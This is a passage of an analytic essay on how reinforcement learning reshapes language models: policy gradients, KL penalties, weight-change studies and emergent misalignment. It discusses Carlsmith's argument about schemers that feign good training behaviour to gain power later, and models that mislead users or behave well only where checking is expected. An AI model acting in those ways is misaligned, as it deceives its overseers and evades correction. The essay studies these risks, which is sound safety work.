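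Linear probes identified only about 39% of the squares correctly, while nonlinear probes identified about 70%. The reconstructed maps were blurry and often missed walls, but they usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, another probe predicted the agent's next four moves correctly 13% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. After the reasoning, it predicted the next move more accurately but sequences of several moves less accurately. By then the model may have needed less of the wider plan, or may have kept it in the written text, which the probe couldn't access.

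The agent's behaviour also suggests that its goal wasn't fully separate from habits it had learned elsewhere. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the maze, 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of attempts. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with goals because collecting keys is common in games.

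The study's evidence about the model's internals is only correlational. The researchers didn't edit the goal's position in the activations to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, and they left such causal tests to future work. Even a successful edit might change only where the agent located the goal, not what it was trying to do, which is the same ambiguity as in the maze experiment. The goal also came from the prompt, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason and follow instructions, so we can't tell from the study what kind of planner, if any, was there after pretraining.

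## Why would changing the target be the cheapest change?

Premise 3 is that changing the target is the easiest way for gradient descent to raise the reward. In most experiments on redirecting a trained network, researchers either chose which part to edit or froze most of the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning can change every weight, so a planner that could take a new target may still keep its old one if some other change raises the reward sooner. To test the premise, we need to know how a reward, which arrives only after the model has acted, changes particular weights.

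### From rewards to weights

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning by following the *policy gradient* ("policy" is the field's word for a system that chooses actions). For each weight, the policy gradient is the rate at which the average reward would change if that weight increased slightly. Nobody can calculate this from the reward alone, because a booked flight has no formula that contains the model's weights. But the weights do determine how likely the model is to make each attempt. If π(*y*) is the probability of attempt *y* and *R*(*y*) is its reward, then

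policy gradient = average of [ *R*(*y*) × gradient of log π(*y*) ],

where the average is over attempts that the model itself makes. The logarithm comes from a small piece of algebra. The average reward is the sum of π(*y*) × *R*(*y*) over all possible attempts, and the gradient of π(*y*) equals π(*y*) times the gradient of log π(*y*). The factor π(*y*) turns the sum back into an average, which developers can estimate by letting the model try the task.

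In practice, reinforcement learning methods usually subtract the task's average reward from each attempt's reward before updating the model. Suppose a model tries four times to book a flight and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so the success counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The update makes the success more likely and the failures less likely, changing each weight in proportion to its effect on those probabilities.

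Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved an upper limit on the size of this gradient for a single prompt in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The limit is proportional to how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights, and it shrinks as the model's attempts earn more similar rewards. The same limit applies to one part of a network if the other weights stay fixed, so a part that barely affects the output receives a small gradient, however useful it might eventually become.

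A working planner already affects the output, so a small change to its target can change what the model does. But if the first half of a half-built circuit computes something useful and the second half hardly passes the result on, strengthening either half alone makes almost no difference.

### A race between old and new machinery

A toy calculation shows how large this difference can be. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a network gives the rewarded action a score, and a higher score makes the action more likely:

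score = *g*·*u* + *a*·*b*

Here *g* is the target setting and *u* is how strongly the existing planner responds to it. The weights *a* and *b* are the two halves of a circuit that training has not yet built. At the start, *g* = 0 and *a* = *b* = 0.01. Training takes ten steps of gradient ascent on the score, and each step changes a weight by 0.1 times the slope of the score with respect to that weight.

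The slope for *g* is *u*. If *u* = 1, *g* rises by 0.1 at every step and reaches 1.0 after ten steps, so repointing adds 1.0 to the score. The slope for each of *a* and *b* is the other's value, so the first step raises them only from 0.01 to 0.011. After ten steps, each is about 0.026, and the new circuit has added about 0.0006 to the score.

If the planner barely responds to the target setting, with *u* = 0.01, then *g* reaches only 0.01 and repointing adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is less than the new circuit adds. With these numbers, repointing still adds more after ten steps as long as *u* is above about 0.024, so the planner doesn't have to be perfectly responsive.

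The new circuit also grows faster as its two halves strengthen each other, and it would overtake even the responsive planner at step 58 if the score could keep rising forever. But a model can't succeed more than 100% of the time, and the real policy gradient multiplies all these slopes by a common factor that shrinks toward zero as the model becomes sure of the rewarded action. If learning effectively stops once the score has risen by 1, repointing reaches that level at step ten, when the new circuit has barely formed.

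Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a head start because the model generates its own training data. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that under certain conditions this makes an agent learn one thing at a time, with long plateaus between them, even when learning several things in parallel would be better. The paper connects the plateaus to saddle points, where the slope is zero although better solutions exist. The toy case starts close to a saddle point. If *a* and *b* were exactly zero, both slopes would be zero and the new circuit would never grow.

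The starting value of 0.01 puts the new circuit at a disadvantage, though. Pretraining may leave many partly useful fragments in a network. If *a* and *b* started at 0.3, the circuit would add about 0.5 in ten steps, half as much as repointing. So the calculation supports reusing any machinery that mostly works, not only a complete planner.

### Which existing part changes?

A base model also has machinery for simulating characters. We can add a third setting to the toy case that strengthens a simulated character, such as a careful travel assistant, and assume the score responds to it with a strength of 1.

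| Change | Response at the start | Added to the score after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repoint a responsive planner | 1 | 1.0 |
| Repoint a barely responsive planner | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Strengthen a simulated character | 1 | 1.0 |
| Build a new circuit | 0.01 for each weight | 0.0006 |

If learning stops when the total has risen by 1, strengthening the character and repointing the search each contribute half. So even if reusing an existing part requires little change, that doesn't show which part gets reused. A small difference in how strongly the two parts respond could break the tie, because a part's contribution grows with the square of its response. A part that responds twice as strongly moves twice as far, and each unit of movement has twice the effect, so it contributes four times as much.

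There is some reason to expect reward to affect the character at least as strongly as the planner. Pretraining constantly pushes a model to work out who wrote a text and continue it accordingly, so the output should be very sensitive to what the model represents about the writer. That representation includes a character's manners and scruples as well as her goal. Reward that strengthens the whole character would probably strengthen some of those other traits along with the goal.

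The toy case also assumes that the target is a single number. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls this kind of system clean. It has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and changing what is in the slot redirects the engine. In a messy system, goals are mixed up with heuristics, impulses and skills. He thinks humans are somewhere in between.

Carlsmith argues that changing a messy system's goal might require changes throughout the system. He imagines two people who work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to help them, while Fred just enjoys doing the job efficiently. Bob will probably be worse at the work even if he tries just as hard, because his compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. Similarly, if a base model's planner at first works poorly for aims that people seldom have, giving it such an aim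 would raise the reward only slightly.

But a messy goal is less of an obstacle for gradient descent than for a human engineer, who has to find the goal before changing it. Suppose the target is spread over 100 settings, each with a response of 0.1. Over the ten steps, each setting moves by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the reward, so together they add 1.0, as much as the single responsive setting. Adjusting 100 rules of thumb could raise the reward just as fast without giving the system a new aim, so a fast rise in reward is weak evidence of repointing.

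### Three meanings of "cheap"

"Cheap" could mean that a solution changes the weights very little, changes the model's output very little, or has a short description. Gradient descent follows the steepest available improvement at each step, which is not quite the same as any of these.

Suppose the planner's response in the toy case is 0.5. Adding 1 to the score by repointing alone would require moving *g* by 2. Building the new circuit would require moving *a* and *b* from 0.01 to about 1, a shorter straight-line distance of 1.4. But gradient descent would still get more than 90% of that increase from repointing, because the score initially rises much faster with *g* than with *a* or *b*. Measuring how far the weights moved is therefore not enough to determine which change was easiest for gradient descent.

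Weight change isn't a good guide to changes in output either, because changing a few weights can matter a lot and many can change with little effect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much of an earlier task it forgot. The shift in its answers on the new task explained about 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with about 58% for the best of their three measures of weight change.

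Description length gives repointing some support, because a planner's new target could take few bits to specify if it points to a concept the model already has. In Carlsmith's rough estimate, if a model has 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), 50 bits are enough to point to any one of them. At one weight per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. Giving a planner a new target could therefore require only a very small change to the model, if the planner can use such a pointer.

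This makes many targets easy to specify, including "help the user", and may do the same for a character. Whether the remaining differences in simplicity matter depends on how training treats simplicity. If an idealised learner's preference for a target halves with each extra bit needed to specify it, a 50-bit difference changes that preference by a factor of about a million billion. If simplicity helps only by freeing weights for other uses, freeing 50 weights in a trillion hardly matters. Carlsmith finds the benefit from freeing weights more convincing, and suspects that the amount freed is very small.

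### Staying close to the base model

There is a more exact theory for small changes in output. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's output probabilities move away from the base model's. They usually measure this change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of an output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the base model, averaged over the trained model's outputs. It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability.

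Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, examined what the best possible model would do under this penalty. If π₀ is the base model and β is the strength of the penalty, the answer is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model is the base model with each output's probability multiplied by an amount that depends only on its reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that covers whole sequences of an agent's steps. The average reward minus the penalty equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence from the trained model to π\*. The first term is fixed and the divergence can't be negative, so the total is highest when the trained model matches π\* exactly.

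Suppose a base model trying to book a flight gets a seat honestly 9% of the time, gets one by making a false statement 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. A seat earns a reward of 1, however the model gets it. With β = 0.5, the best model gets a seat honestly in about 41% of attempts and by a false statement in about 4.5%. With β = 0.1, these figures rise to about 90% and 10%. The model succeeds far more often, but it still makes one false statement for every nine honest bookings.

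This is what a conditioned predictor would do. It would continue the base model's text as if the booking had succeeded and leave everything unrelated to success unchanged. So in *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues thought that a KL penalty would be effective at keeping a model predictive, if the theory held in practice. A planner aimed only at getting the seat would have no reason to preserve the nine-to-one ratio or the base model's phrasing.

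But the formula describes only the outputs, not how the network produces them. A network could change only its planner's target and keep its machinery for phrasing and manners. It could also match π\* on every training task and act differently elsewhere, since the penalty usually applies only to text from training. Even if the result is a conditioned predictor, several conditions may fit the reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of rewarding a model for pictures that people find beautiful. The model might predict a more beautiful world, or it might predict a flatterer who wants the rater's approval.

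Small differences in reward can also change behaviour a lot when the penalty is weak. Suppose honest bookings take longer and earn only 0.8. With β = 0.1, the best model makes about 7 false statements for every 9 honest bookings. Lowering β to 0.05 raises this to about 6 false statements for every honest booking. The penalty preserves the base model's tendency to book honestly only while the extra reward for false statements is small by comparison.

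### Where practice departs from the formula

Some developers leave out the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training models to reason at length, drops it on the grounds that such a model may move far from its starting point anyway. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that other large training runs have also succeeded without it. According to Korbak and colleagues, a model perfectly optimized for reward alone would put all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If one answer scored even slightly higher than the rest, the model would always give that answer.

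Shenfeld and colleagues give a reason to expect limited changes to the model even without a penalty. They proved that, in a simplified setting where each answer is either right or wrong, the policy gradient converges to the successful model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. In the flight example, that model would keep the nine-to-one ratio. Intuitively, a model learns from its own attempts, so each update shifts probability among things it already does.

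This convergence result requires conditions that ordinary networks may not meet. In a model that chooses between answers by giving each a separate score, the average push on a correct answer's score is proportional to that answer's current probability. The honest booking would therefore get nine times the push of the false statement, and the ratio would drift well beyond nine to one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising average reward is enough to make a model settle on a few outputs. The drift favours whichever successful behaviour the base model already produces most often, which in this example is the honest one. This is another reason to expect familiar characters to do well early in training.

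Developers who do use a penalty may not get the one they intended. They have to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and there are several ways to do it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that three of the four it studied push the weights in a different direction from the true penalty. One has an average effect of exactly zero, so it adds noise without holding the model near its starting point. Another is used in GRPO, one of the most popular training methods.

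These departures may have little effect on whether the model stays predictive. Developers can also stop training before the model moves too far from the base model. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this often works about as well as an explicit penalty, though they acknowledge that Korbak's exact result doesn't carry over to early stopping. The theory most strongly supports the view that the model is a conditioned predictor when training is light and keeps it close to the base model, and this support weakens as developers train longer with less restraint.

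### Actions the model never tries

The policy gradient averages over the model's attempts, so an action the model never tries doesn't affect the update. Suppose a travel assistant could get much better fares by phoning airlines, but never phones anyone. A planner aimed at the lowest fare would start phoning and get a higher reward. But none of the training attempts includes a phone call, so the gradient doesn't favour the new target because of the fares that phoning would get.

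The same problem affects useless habits. If the assistant checks the weather before every booking, successful and failed attempts both include the check, so training has no attempts without it for comparison and won't remove it based on results. The update will make skipping more likely only if the assistant sometimes skips the check and saves time by doing so. A model's existing behavior therefore limits what it can learn from the reward.

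The formula for the best model doesn't reflect this difficulty. Suppose a base model phones an airline once in a billion attempts, phoning earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β = 0.05. According to the formula, the best model would phone about a third of the time. But a training run of a million attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of including any phone calls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even the best model would never take an action to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero.

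Razin and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real language models. In three of the seven sets of tasks they examined, there were many prompts where the pretrained model's attempts all earned nearly the same low reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved its reward on those prompts. They expect this especially when developers try to reverse something the model already does. A little supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped a lot. For some sets of tasks, fine-tuning on good answers to 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

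So the objection limits which targets reward can select early on, but it doesn't rule out repointing. A target can gain strength from actions it shares with the model's existing behaviour. "Please the rater" and "help the traveller" both lead to good itineraries, so training can strengthen either one before the model has taken any action that only a rater-pleaser would take. As the model changes, it produces new actions, and some that were once too rare to matter may become common enough to earn reward. Developers who want inventive agents also have reason to encourage varied attempts. The first new targets should resemble those of people in the training text, but later ones might not.

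### The nearest goal that earns maximum reward

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a more worrying version of premise 3. A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith considers the possibility that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, would create a schemer because turning the model into one is the nearest way to get maximum reward.

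In this argument, by the time a model understands that it is in training, it probably has a goal that earns a good deal of reward but not the maximum. It knows enough that it could do whatever training rewards if it had a motive. Almost any ambitious long-term goal would supply one, because doing what training rewards would keep further training from changing the goal. If giving the model such a goal is the easiest way to raise its reward to the maximum, gradient descent will turn it into a schemer. Carlsmith uses "easiest" to mean roughly the direction in which reward rises most steeply.

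He thinks the large number of suitable goals makes this worrying. A model that wants gold coins now could come to want gold coins forever, and many other goals could be extended in the same way. He compares this to a man who lives within ten miles of ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. The nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, even if any one Mexican restaurant is as likely to be close as any one Chinese restaurant. The comparison is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same neighbourhood. Similarly, every goal of this kind may require the same difficult change, such as caring about what happens after the task ends.

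Gradient descent adjusts every parameter that affects the training objective at once, rather than moving the model toward a single goal. If a hundred different goals were each a small change away, training could leave the model with a mixture of them, and some might conflict.

Carlsmith's main objection is that each small step has to raise the reward. Suppose the model that collects coins starts to care slightly about coins after the task ends. This won't make it collect more coins during the task, and it might collect fewer if it diverts some effort to the future. The change raises the reward only once the model cares enough about the future to behave well for strategic reasons and can work out that strategy. Gradient descent may never get that far. Carlsmith isn't willing to rely on this, because a network with so many weights may contain a gradual path that nobody has thought of.

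Ordinary repointing can happen in smaller steps. If a travel planner gives slightly more weight to what raters like, its itineraries can score slightly better straight away. The objection is therefore stronger against a sudden change to scheming than against premise 3 in general.

Earlier training may also have left the model with goals that are only a small change away from harmless ones. A model that has learned a slightly wrong idea of honesty could earn more reward if training corrected the idea, which seems at least as easy as making it seek power. Carlsmith thinks this point is stronger if the system is messy. If its habits and patterns of attention all concern the task at hand, adjusting them for the same task is easier than redirecting them toward the distant future. The model might also come to pursue the reward itself, and the argument doesn't settle how often this would happen.

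Because of these considerations, Carlsmith has "some substantive additional worry" about schemers. He put the overall chance of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained by the methods of 2023 on varied long tasks in the real world. That figure covers every route to scheming, including one where a model acquires an ambitious goal by accident and only then begins to scheme. The nearest-goal argument rests on the assumption that the order of training has a lasting effect, since otherwise further training could undo whichever change was easiest at first. Elsewhere in his report, Carlsmith drops this assumption and asks which kind of model training would favour in the end, for example because its goal is simpler.

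Carlsmith's argument starts with a model that already has a goal. But a base model may learn a lot about AI training from its text before it has any goal of its own. Reinforcement learning would then have to produce its first goal, and a simulated helper would already be available when that training began.

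## What does reinforcement learning change in language models?

Premise 3 is a claim about what gradient descent does to real models, and researchers can partly check it because some developers publish a model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning. If training reuses what pretraining built, the base model should already contain most of what the trained model needs. But reuse could take several forms. Suppose a travel assistant books twice as many flights after training. It may have learned when to use a skill it already had, such as checking a second airline. It may now simulate a more diligent agent, or it may be planning to get the reward. A small change to the weights could produce any of these results.

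### How many weights change?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training with seven methods, some of which learn from fixed comparisons between answers rather than from the model's own attempts. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, and 86% of its weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of weights unchanged.

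Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting model, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. They did this with two training methods. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first training, with every weight within 0.0001 of its value there. In one case, the restricted model solved 72.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first training.

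The changed weights were spread across nearly every layer, and the changes within a layer couldn't be summarised as movement in a few directions. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning edits one small component, such as a planner's destination. The researchers also had to complete the full training before they knew which weights to leave free.

Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same rounded value afterwards. A change shows up after rounding only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move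 by about 0.00008, which would take some 26 steps in the same direction because a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise number format, the sparsity vanished and the model performed just as well.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remeasured the share of weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged, using a method suited to bfloat16, and found that it ranged from 36% to 92%. The two lowest figures, 38.4% and 36.3%, came from versions of ProRL, a model trained for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and puzzles. In three other models trained from the same starting point, 45.5–53.8% of weights were unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows during training, though Mukherjee and colleagues saw it level off at about 20% in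 one run. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much very long training changes a model.

The location of the changed weights is better evidence of reuse than their number. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting weights on different data with different methods. In the layer they examined, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with roughly 37–47% by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when they rearranged the starting model's weights without changing its outputs. So the arrangement of weights after pretraining influences which ones reinforcement learning changes, though this doesn't show what those weights compute. *Sparsity Curse* adds that the weights of separately trained models move in different directions, so the models may change many of the same weights without learning the same thing.

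A change that looks small in a model's raw activations may still matter. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on four tasks. The activations pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical. Chopra then used a *sparse autoencoder* to break the activations into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Measured on these features, similarity to the original model was as low as 0.56 in a late layer. The autoencoder was trained on the original model, so part of this difference may come from errors in how it breaks down the new model's activations.

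### Training with thirteen numbers

Another way to measure what reinforcement learning adds is to limit how much it can store. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion weights on school mathematics problems, but adjusted only 13 numbers. A fixed random mapping turned those numbers into changes throughout the network. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

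On a set of six mathematics tests, most of them harder, training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance.

Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to what each kind of training requires a model to learn. A reward for booking a flight shows only whether an attempt worked. A written demonstration also contains the demonstrator's phrasing and habits, and supervised training penalises the model for failing to reproduce them. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. The school mathematics run had 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, whereas thirteen numbers at 16 bits each hold only 208 bits.

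A method for solving mathematics problems from scratch wouldn't fit in 208 bits, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. The result may partly reflect the choice of model. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers to do equally well. Both had already been through instruction training, so neither was a base model.

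But 208 bits would also be plenty for a new goal, which Carlsmith roughly estimates needs only about 50. The experiment therefore rebuts the objection that a new goal couldn't fit into a tiny update. It isn't evidence for a new goal over "write longer solutions" or "write like a careful student", which would fit just as easily.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, found something similar without using reward. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each weight matrix could change only along a single learned direction, so training adjusted less than 0.03% as many numbers as the full model has. On three tests, this achieved 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 23% to 50%,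 compared with 60% for full fine-tuning.

Some of the added parts responded to recognisable things, such as the word "Wait" or symbols in an equation. But when the researchers tried to use these parts to control the model's behaviour, the results were inconclusive. The parts may detect steps in the reasoning without determining what the model does next.

### Skills that were already there

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and try another approach, which researchers call *backtracking*. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking by comparing a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters to a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

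The researchers ran the base model on text that the reasoning model had written. They averaged the base model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, and subtracted the average over the whole text. Adding the resulting direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model's did not. A direction calculated from the reasoning model was similar, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical, and it didn't make the base model backtrack either.

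So fine-tuning reused something the base model already represented, perhaps uncertainty about the current approach, by connecting it to a new behaviour. But the direction was also active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the study covers a single model that learned by imitation. Backtracking is also useful for almost any goal, so its origin isn't evidence of which goal the model has.

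In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories of steps, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a direction that pushed the base model toward that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

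For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one. For four models trained to imitate R1, it closed only about 11%. The results for three of the models trained with reinforcement learning show how much depends on the difficulty of the test:

| Model size (parameters) | Test | Base model | Base model with added directions | After reinforcement learning |
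|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | School mathematics | 25.0% | 43.2% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Competition mathematics | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 7 billion | School mathematics | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| 7 billion | Competition mathematics | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% |
| 32 billion | School mathematics | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| 32 billion | Competition mathematics | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |

Venhoff and colleagues had to intervene on only about 5–12% of tokens. Random directions of the same size made the base model worse, and choosing the category at random closed only 20–28% of the gap. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation can teach it new ones.

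That is probably right for much of the improvement, but the two larger models closed only 50–60% of the gap in competition mathematics. The remaining gap could reflect new skill or a limitation of the method. The reasoning model may also have contributed something besides timing, since the researchers trained the directions to reproduce its next tokens.

The experiment can't rule out a new target, because the reasoning model decided when to check a result. Those decisions could come from a habit, such as checking after every long calculation, or from planning aimed at getting the answer right. To distinguish the two, researchers could test whether the model still checks when checking makes a correct answer less likely.

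*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a model's reasoning as movement between a limited number of internal states, and finds that fine-tuned models have more distinct patterns of movement than their base models. It concludes that fine-tuning reorganises the whole reasoning process. Fine-tuning could still be teaching a model when to use skills it already has, because a model that uses the same steps in a better order would also move between its states differently. Base models got better at hard problems when the fine-tuned patterns were transplanted into them, which suggests that they could already carry out many of the steps.

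### Can training create new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts at a problem has about a 72% chance of solving it within 128 attempts (1 − 0.99^128).

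The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

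Training therefore made the model much more likely to produce some solutions, while it stopped producing others. This fits the policy gradient's tendency to favour whichever successful behaviour is already most common. Suppose a base model usually tries algebra and occasionally draws a diagram. If algebra solves most of the training problems, the model may stop drawing diagrams and then fail on the few problems that need one.

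The ProRL researchers at NVIDIA reported a different result in 2025. After much longer training, their model solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt, especially in unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. Lifan Yuan and colleagues found evidence of new skills in a more controlled setting the same year. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying two in a row. The model went on to handle longer chains than any it had been rewarded for. Supervised training on correct solutions to the same two-step problems didn't have this effect.

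The two sides are closer than they seem. A model that can already apply each operation learns to combine them reliably, and whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Greater reliability can make an enormous difference on long tasks. If a travel assistant gets each of twenty steps right half the time, it completes the whole booking about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 99% per step, it completes 82% of bookings. An ordinary test would not have found this ability in the base model, even though the model could already perform each step.

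The order of the problems may also matter, because practice on easier problems can help a model solve a harder one for the first time, and the reward can then reinforce that success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can take a model beyond what its base model could do.

Evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities makes it more plausible that it could build a new planner instead of redirecting an existing search. The studies that found it mostly reuses existing abilities generally tested mathematics in models with at most 32 billion parameters. Leading developers now train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning, so the evidence for reuse is weakest for the systems that matter most to the argument about redirected search.

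### Why broad misbehaviour is easier to learn

None of these experiments compares a change in a model's general aims with a narrower change that would satisfy the training equally well. The closest comparison comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others.

Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions about other topics, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans.

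In another version of the training data, the code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The model trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned. The misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

The effect is puzzling because the model could have fitted the training data just as well by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving normally. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why models don't do this, using an open Qwen model and examples of harmful medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model broadly misaligned. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to add a KL penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They could then compare the narrowly and broadly misaligned models.

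The researchers first compared efficiency by scaling the two changes to the same overall size and measuring how well each model predicted the harmful medical advice. The broad solution did better, so it improved predictions more for the same amount of change. They then tested stability by adding random disturbances to each solution, and the narrow one deteriorated faster. When they removed the penalty and kept training the narrowly misaligned model, it drifted toward the broad solution.

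Suppose that making a model give harmful advice in general takes a change of length 1, and that limiting the advice to medicine takes another change of length 1 at right angles to the first. The narrow solution needs both changes, so its length is √2, or about 1.4. Because the training examples are all about medicine, the model can fit them without the second change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found that the broad change had more effect on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it used a distinction the model already relied on.

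This is good evidence for one part of premise 3. Gradient descent adjusted something general that pretraining had built, even though a narrower change would have fitted the examples. It also gives some support to premise 5, because training on one subject changed behaviour on many others. A developer who rewards a model for misleading users in one kind of task shouldn't assume the effect will be limited to that task.

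But the general thing that changed need not be a goal the model plans toward. A model could give harmful medical advice by simulating a careless or malicious adviser, without planning to harm anyone. Betley's model also answered normally about 80% of the time on the selected questions, which would be surprising if a single new aim controlled everything it did. An unreliable shift toward a different character seems a simpler explanation than an agent hiding its aim in those answers.

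Both experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, which showed the model exactly what to write. Under an outcome reward, a well-behaved model might never learn to give harmful advice, because it would seldom give any for training to reinforce. If it did start, the reward might favour a different solution. When a rater is trying to reward good advice, harmful advice earns a high score only if the rater can't recognise it. A model that learned this would have a reason to behave well wherever it expected someone to check.

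## Would the result be one agent with one goal in the world?

A travel assistant that raters reward for good bookings might come to pursue the raters' approval. Premise 4 is that reward selects a target in the world, such as that approval. Premise 5 is that the target then governs everything the model does, including writing stories and reviewing code. But the same rewards could instead result in a conditioned predictor, a simulated character that appears in nearly every conversation, or a bundle of heuristics in which some rules have become stronger. The agent and these alternatives could all book flights well, so researchers can tell them apart only in situations where they would behave differently.

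### A predictor under a new condition

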